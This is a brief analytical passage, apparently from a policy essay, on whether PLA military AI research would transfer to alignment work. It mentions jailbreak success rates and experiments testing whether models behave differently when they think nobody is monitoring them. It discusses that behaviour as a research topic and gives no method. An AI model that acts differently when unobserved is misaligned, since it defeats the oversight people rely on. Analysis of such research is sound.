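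This argument concerns what PLA researchers could do. In its published requests, the PLA seeks prototypes within months, and officers judge them by whether they work on the task at hand. A team under that pressure would look first for failures that an enemy could cause in the next war, and would have less reason to study failures that may appear only in models more capable than any it uses. Published experiments from a PLA laboratory on whether models behave differently when given signs that nobody is monitoring them would be much better evidence of transfer to alignment research than another jailbreak with a higher success rate.
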